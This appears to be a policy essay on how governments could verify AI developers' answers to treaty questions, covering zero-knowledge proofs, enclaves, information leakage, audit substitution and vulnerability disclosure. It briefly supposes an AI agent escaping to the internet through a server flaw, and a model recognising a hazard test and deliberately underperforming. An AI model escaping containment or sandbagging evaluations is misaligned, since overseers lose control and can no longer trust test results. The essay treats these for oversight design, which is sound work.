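The system that Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, describes would work roughly like this for a government's question:

1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights.
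2. The auditor sends a test question.
3. The developer runs the model and keeps the intermediate results of each layer.
4. For each layer, it produces a short proof that the output follows from the layer's input and from the weights behind the published fingerprint.
5. A chain of fingerprints links the layers, so the developer cannot replace one halfway through.
6. The auditor receives the answer and the proofs, and accepts the answer only if every proof and every link is valid.

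For a model with 32 layers, Wang puts the chance that a false answer would pass at about 3 in 10³⁷, provided the underlying cryptography holds. The proof for a 12-layer model is only about 83 kilobytes, but producing it takes a lot of computation. Wang measured complete layers only at small sizes, and projects that proving one pass through GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, would take about 14 minutes on a graphics chip.

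Other systems have handled larger models, but slowly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds for a proof about Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion weights. For the 13-billion-weight version, *DiFR* (2025) reports a proving time of 803 seconds per pass through the model. A model normally makes one pass per token, so proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days, according to an estimate cited in *DiFR*.

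At that rate, the 400-answer test would take about five years. The developer could instead generate each answer normally and then try to prove the whole text in a single pass. If that worked, the test would take just under four days. Both estimates are for a small model from 2023.

Faster methods give up some secrecy. The one in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* takes only milliseconds, but it shows the checker a sample of the model's weights and intermediate results each time. That might be acceptable for a single check by a friendly regulator, but a rival that could demand thousands of checks would collect a large part of the model.

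Wang's method also shows the auditor the model's answer, which a developer should not send abroad if the question was, for example, how to sabotage a power station. To keep the answer hidden, the developer would also have to prove that a grading program had graded it correctly, which adds work. An enclave keeps the answer hidden without this extra proof because it releases only the final result.

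Zero-knowledge proofs are therefore ready for small models and perhaps for single questions to medium-sized ones, but not for a full hazard test of a leading model. Researchers are also trying to prove facts about how a developer trained a model, which *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers. Such proofs would be valuable for treaties that limit training, because testing the finished model cannot show how much computing power the developer used to train it.

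### One question answered in different ways

Suppose Australia asks whether the version of a model that OpenAI now sells passed a hazard test called Gridlock. The test and its numbers are invented. Gridlock has 400 tasks that involve breaking into power grid controls, and a model passes if it completes fewer than 20. The version OpenAI sells completed 12.

Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the most that a single yes-or-no answer can convey. A whole-number score from 0 to 400 has 401 possible values, so it takes just under 9 bits.

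| Way of answering | What Australia learns | Most it could convey | What Australia takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | The model passed | 1 bit | The whole answer |
| Redacted report | 12 tasks out of 400, the date, the version and how many attempts the model had | 9 bits for the score, up to about 240,000 for ten pages of text | That the report is genuine and the cuts are fair |
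| Third party's finding | The model passed, and the tested version is the one on sale | 2 bits | The auditor's skill and honesty |
| Supervised reading | As much of the tasks and the model's attempts as the reader remembers | No firm limit | That the records are complete |
| Open test run | All 400 answers in full | About 3 million bits | That this is the model on sale |
| Test run in an enclave | The model passed, with a certificate | 1 bit, if the fingerprints are already public | The chip's manufacturer, and that this is the model on sale |

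The signed statement and the enclave's answer each reveal one bit of information to Australia, but the enclave's answer is much more credible because OpenAI could not simply have made it up.

The exact score may be more useful than a pass-or-fail result. A model that completed 12 tasks has a comfortable margin, while one that completed 19 might fail if retested. OpenAI could convey most of this by disclosing only that the score was below 15, which reveals at most one more bit of information than the pass alone.

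Australia should probably start with the signed statement and the redacted report, which would take OpenAI a few days. It could keep the enclave for cases where the report contradicted Australia's own logs. If Australia wanted to know why the model had failed at a task, supervised reading would be better than another test, because a score cannot explain the failure.

### What twenty answers can give away

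Twenty yes-or-no answers can form 2²⁰ (1,048,576) different patterns. Australia receives one of them, so it learns at most 20 bits, whatever it asks. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, contains 1.6 trillion bits. At 20 bits a round, copying it would take 80 billion rounds of questions.

This limit holds only if every answer is yes or no. If OpenAI can also decline to answer, each reply has three possible values, and twenty replies can convey almost 32 bits. An explanatory note adds more, and even a delay can reveal something if OpenAI always answers easy questions the same day. But Australia learns less than one bit from an answer it already expected.

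A few bits can still matter a great deal, because some secrets contain little information. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify a six-digit access code. If each question halves the remaining range, ten are enough to find out what share of its computing power a developer spends on one stage of training, to within a tenth of a percentage point. A competitor might pay a lot for that number. Sometimes a single bit is enough to help an attacker. "Has OpenAI repaired the flaw that let its agent out?" is a reasonable question, but an attacker who learned that the answer was "no" would know to act before the flaw was repaired.

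A treaty could limit the number of questions about how a developer built a model, and count questions from allied states together, since allies might pool the answers. It should not limit questions about an incident in the same way, because investigators need to follow up on what they learn, and a list fixed in advance would miss whatever nobody had thought of. Officials should also consider each new question alongside the earlier ones, because an answer that seems harmless on its own may reveal a secret when combined with previous answers.

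### False answers

None of the technical aids can establish whether a person is telling the truth. A false report still has a valid fingerprint. An enclave can run a hazard test, but it cannot show whether someone stole a copy of the weights last March.

The best protection is to record the evidence before anyone knows what the question will be. If a developer fingerprints its logs every day, it would have to falsify them the same day to mislead anyone later. Kushe suggests that trade agreements should require firms to keep logs and records of a model's inputs and outputs, and to produce them in response to a lawful request. A regulator could then check a few answers each year against the fingerprinted originals. These checks would not catch every lie, but an executive who signed a false statement would risk a penalty.

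Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and employee interviews to work for a wide range of claims, and neither needs new technology. Few governments would let foreign officials question their engineers, so the developer's own regulator would have to hold the interviews and pass on what it learned, which is little help if the government itself wants to deceive.

### Testing the wrong model

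Wang warns that a company could substitute a cheaper model, secretly compress a model, or return stored answers. A developer facing a hazard test is instead tempted to submit a more cautious model than the one it sells. A fingerprint identifies the file the auditor tested, but it doesn't show whether the developer uses the same file to serve customers.

Schnabl and colleagues would solve this by serving customers from enclaves too, so that each reply came with a certificate naming the audited model. That would be a huge undertaking for a popular chatbot. It would be easier for the home regulator to choose some of the developer's servers at random, without warning, and fingerprint the weights running on them. The developer could still get away with cheating on servers that the regulator did not choose, but it would risk being caught each time.

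The fingerprint should cover the developer's filters, the standing instructions and the list of tools as well as the weights, and the answer should specify which filters, instructions and tools were active during the test. The same model may refuse a dangerous task with the filters on and complete it with them off, and an agent with internet access can do things that the bare model cannot. Even with these details, an enclave will certify a misleading score if the model recognises the test and deliberately does badly.

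### Leaks by the receiving government

Once an answer has left the country, its secrecy depends on the government that receives it. The confidentiality annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention and Article 78 of the EU's AI Act both restrict what recipients may do with company secrets, but neither can undo a leak, and spies may steal the answer even from a ministry that follows every rule.

The requested state can prepare for leaks by assuming that a rival will eventually read whatever it sends. It could word each copy slightly differently, so that a leaked copy would show which government it came from. It could also let foreign officials read the more sensitive parts at its embassy without taking a copy. If a recipient leaked an answer, the requested state could still answer that recipient's later questions, but only through supervised reading.

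But if a warning is so restricted that only two people in Canberra may read it, the engineers who run the government portal cannot act on it. The requested state should therefore send a short version that Australia can pass to those engineers, along with any confidential one.

### Answers that expose a weakness

A truthful account of a failed safeguard can help an attacker. For example, a full description of the server flaw that let OpenAI's agent reach the internet would have helped attackers until someone fixed the flaw.

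Security researchers usually tell the software's maker about a flaw first and publish the details after a repair. A requested state could divide its answer the same way. In the first 48 hours, it would send only the basic facts and the signs that Australia should look for in its logs. The technical explanation would follow after the repair or on a fixed date, whichever came first. Without that date, a developer could keep the explanation secret indefinitely by delaying the repair.

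If Australia uses the same software, its systems would remain exposed while Washington waited, and an attacker might find the flaw independently. In that case, the requested state should tell Australia's security agency at once how to block the attack, even if it cannot yet explain how the attack works.
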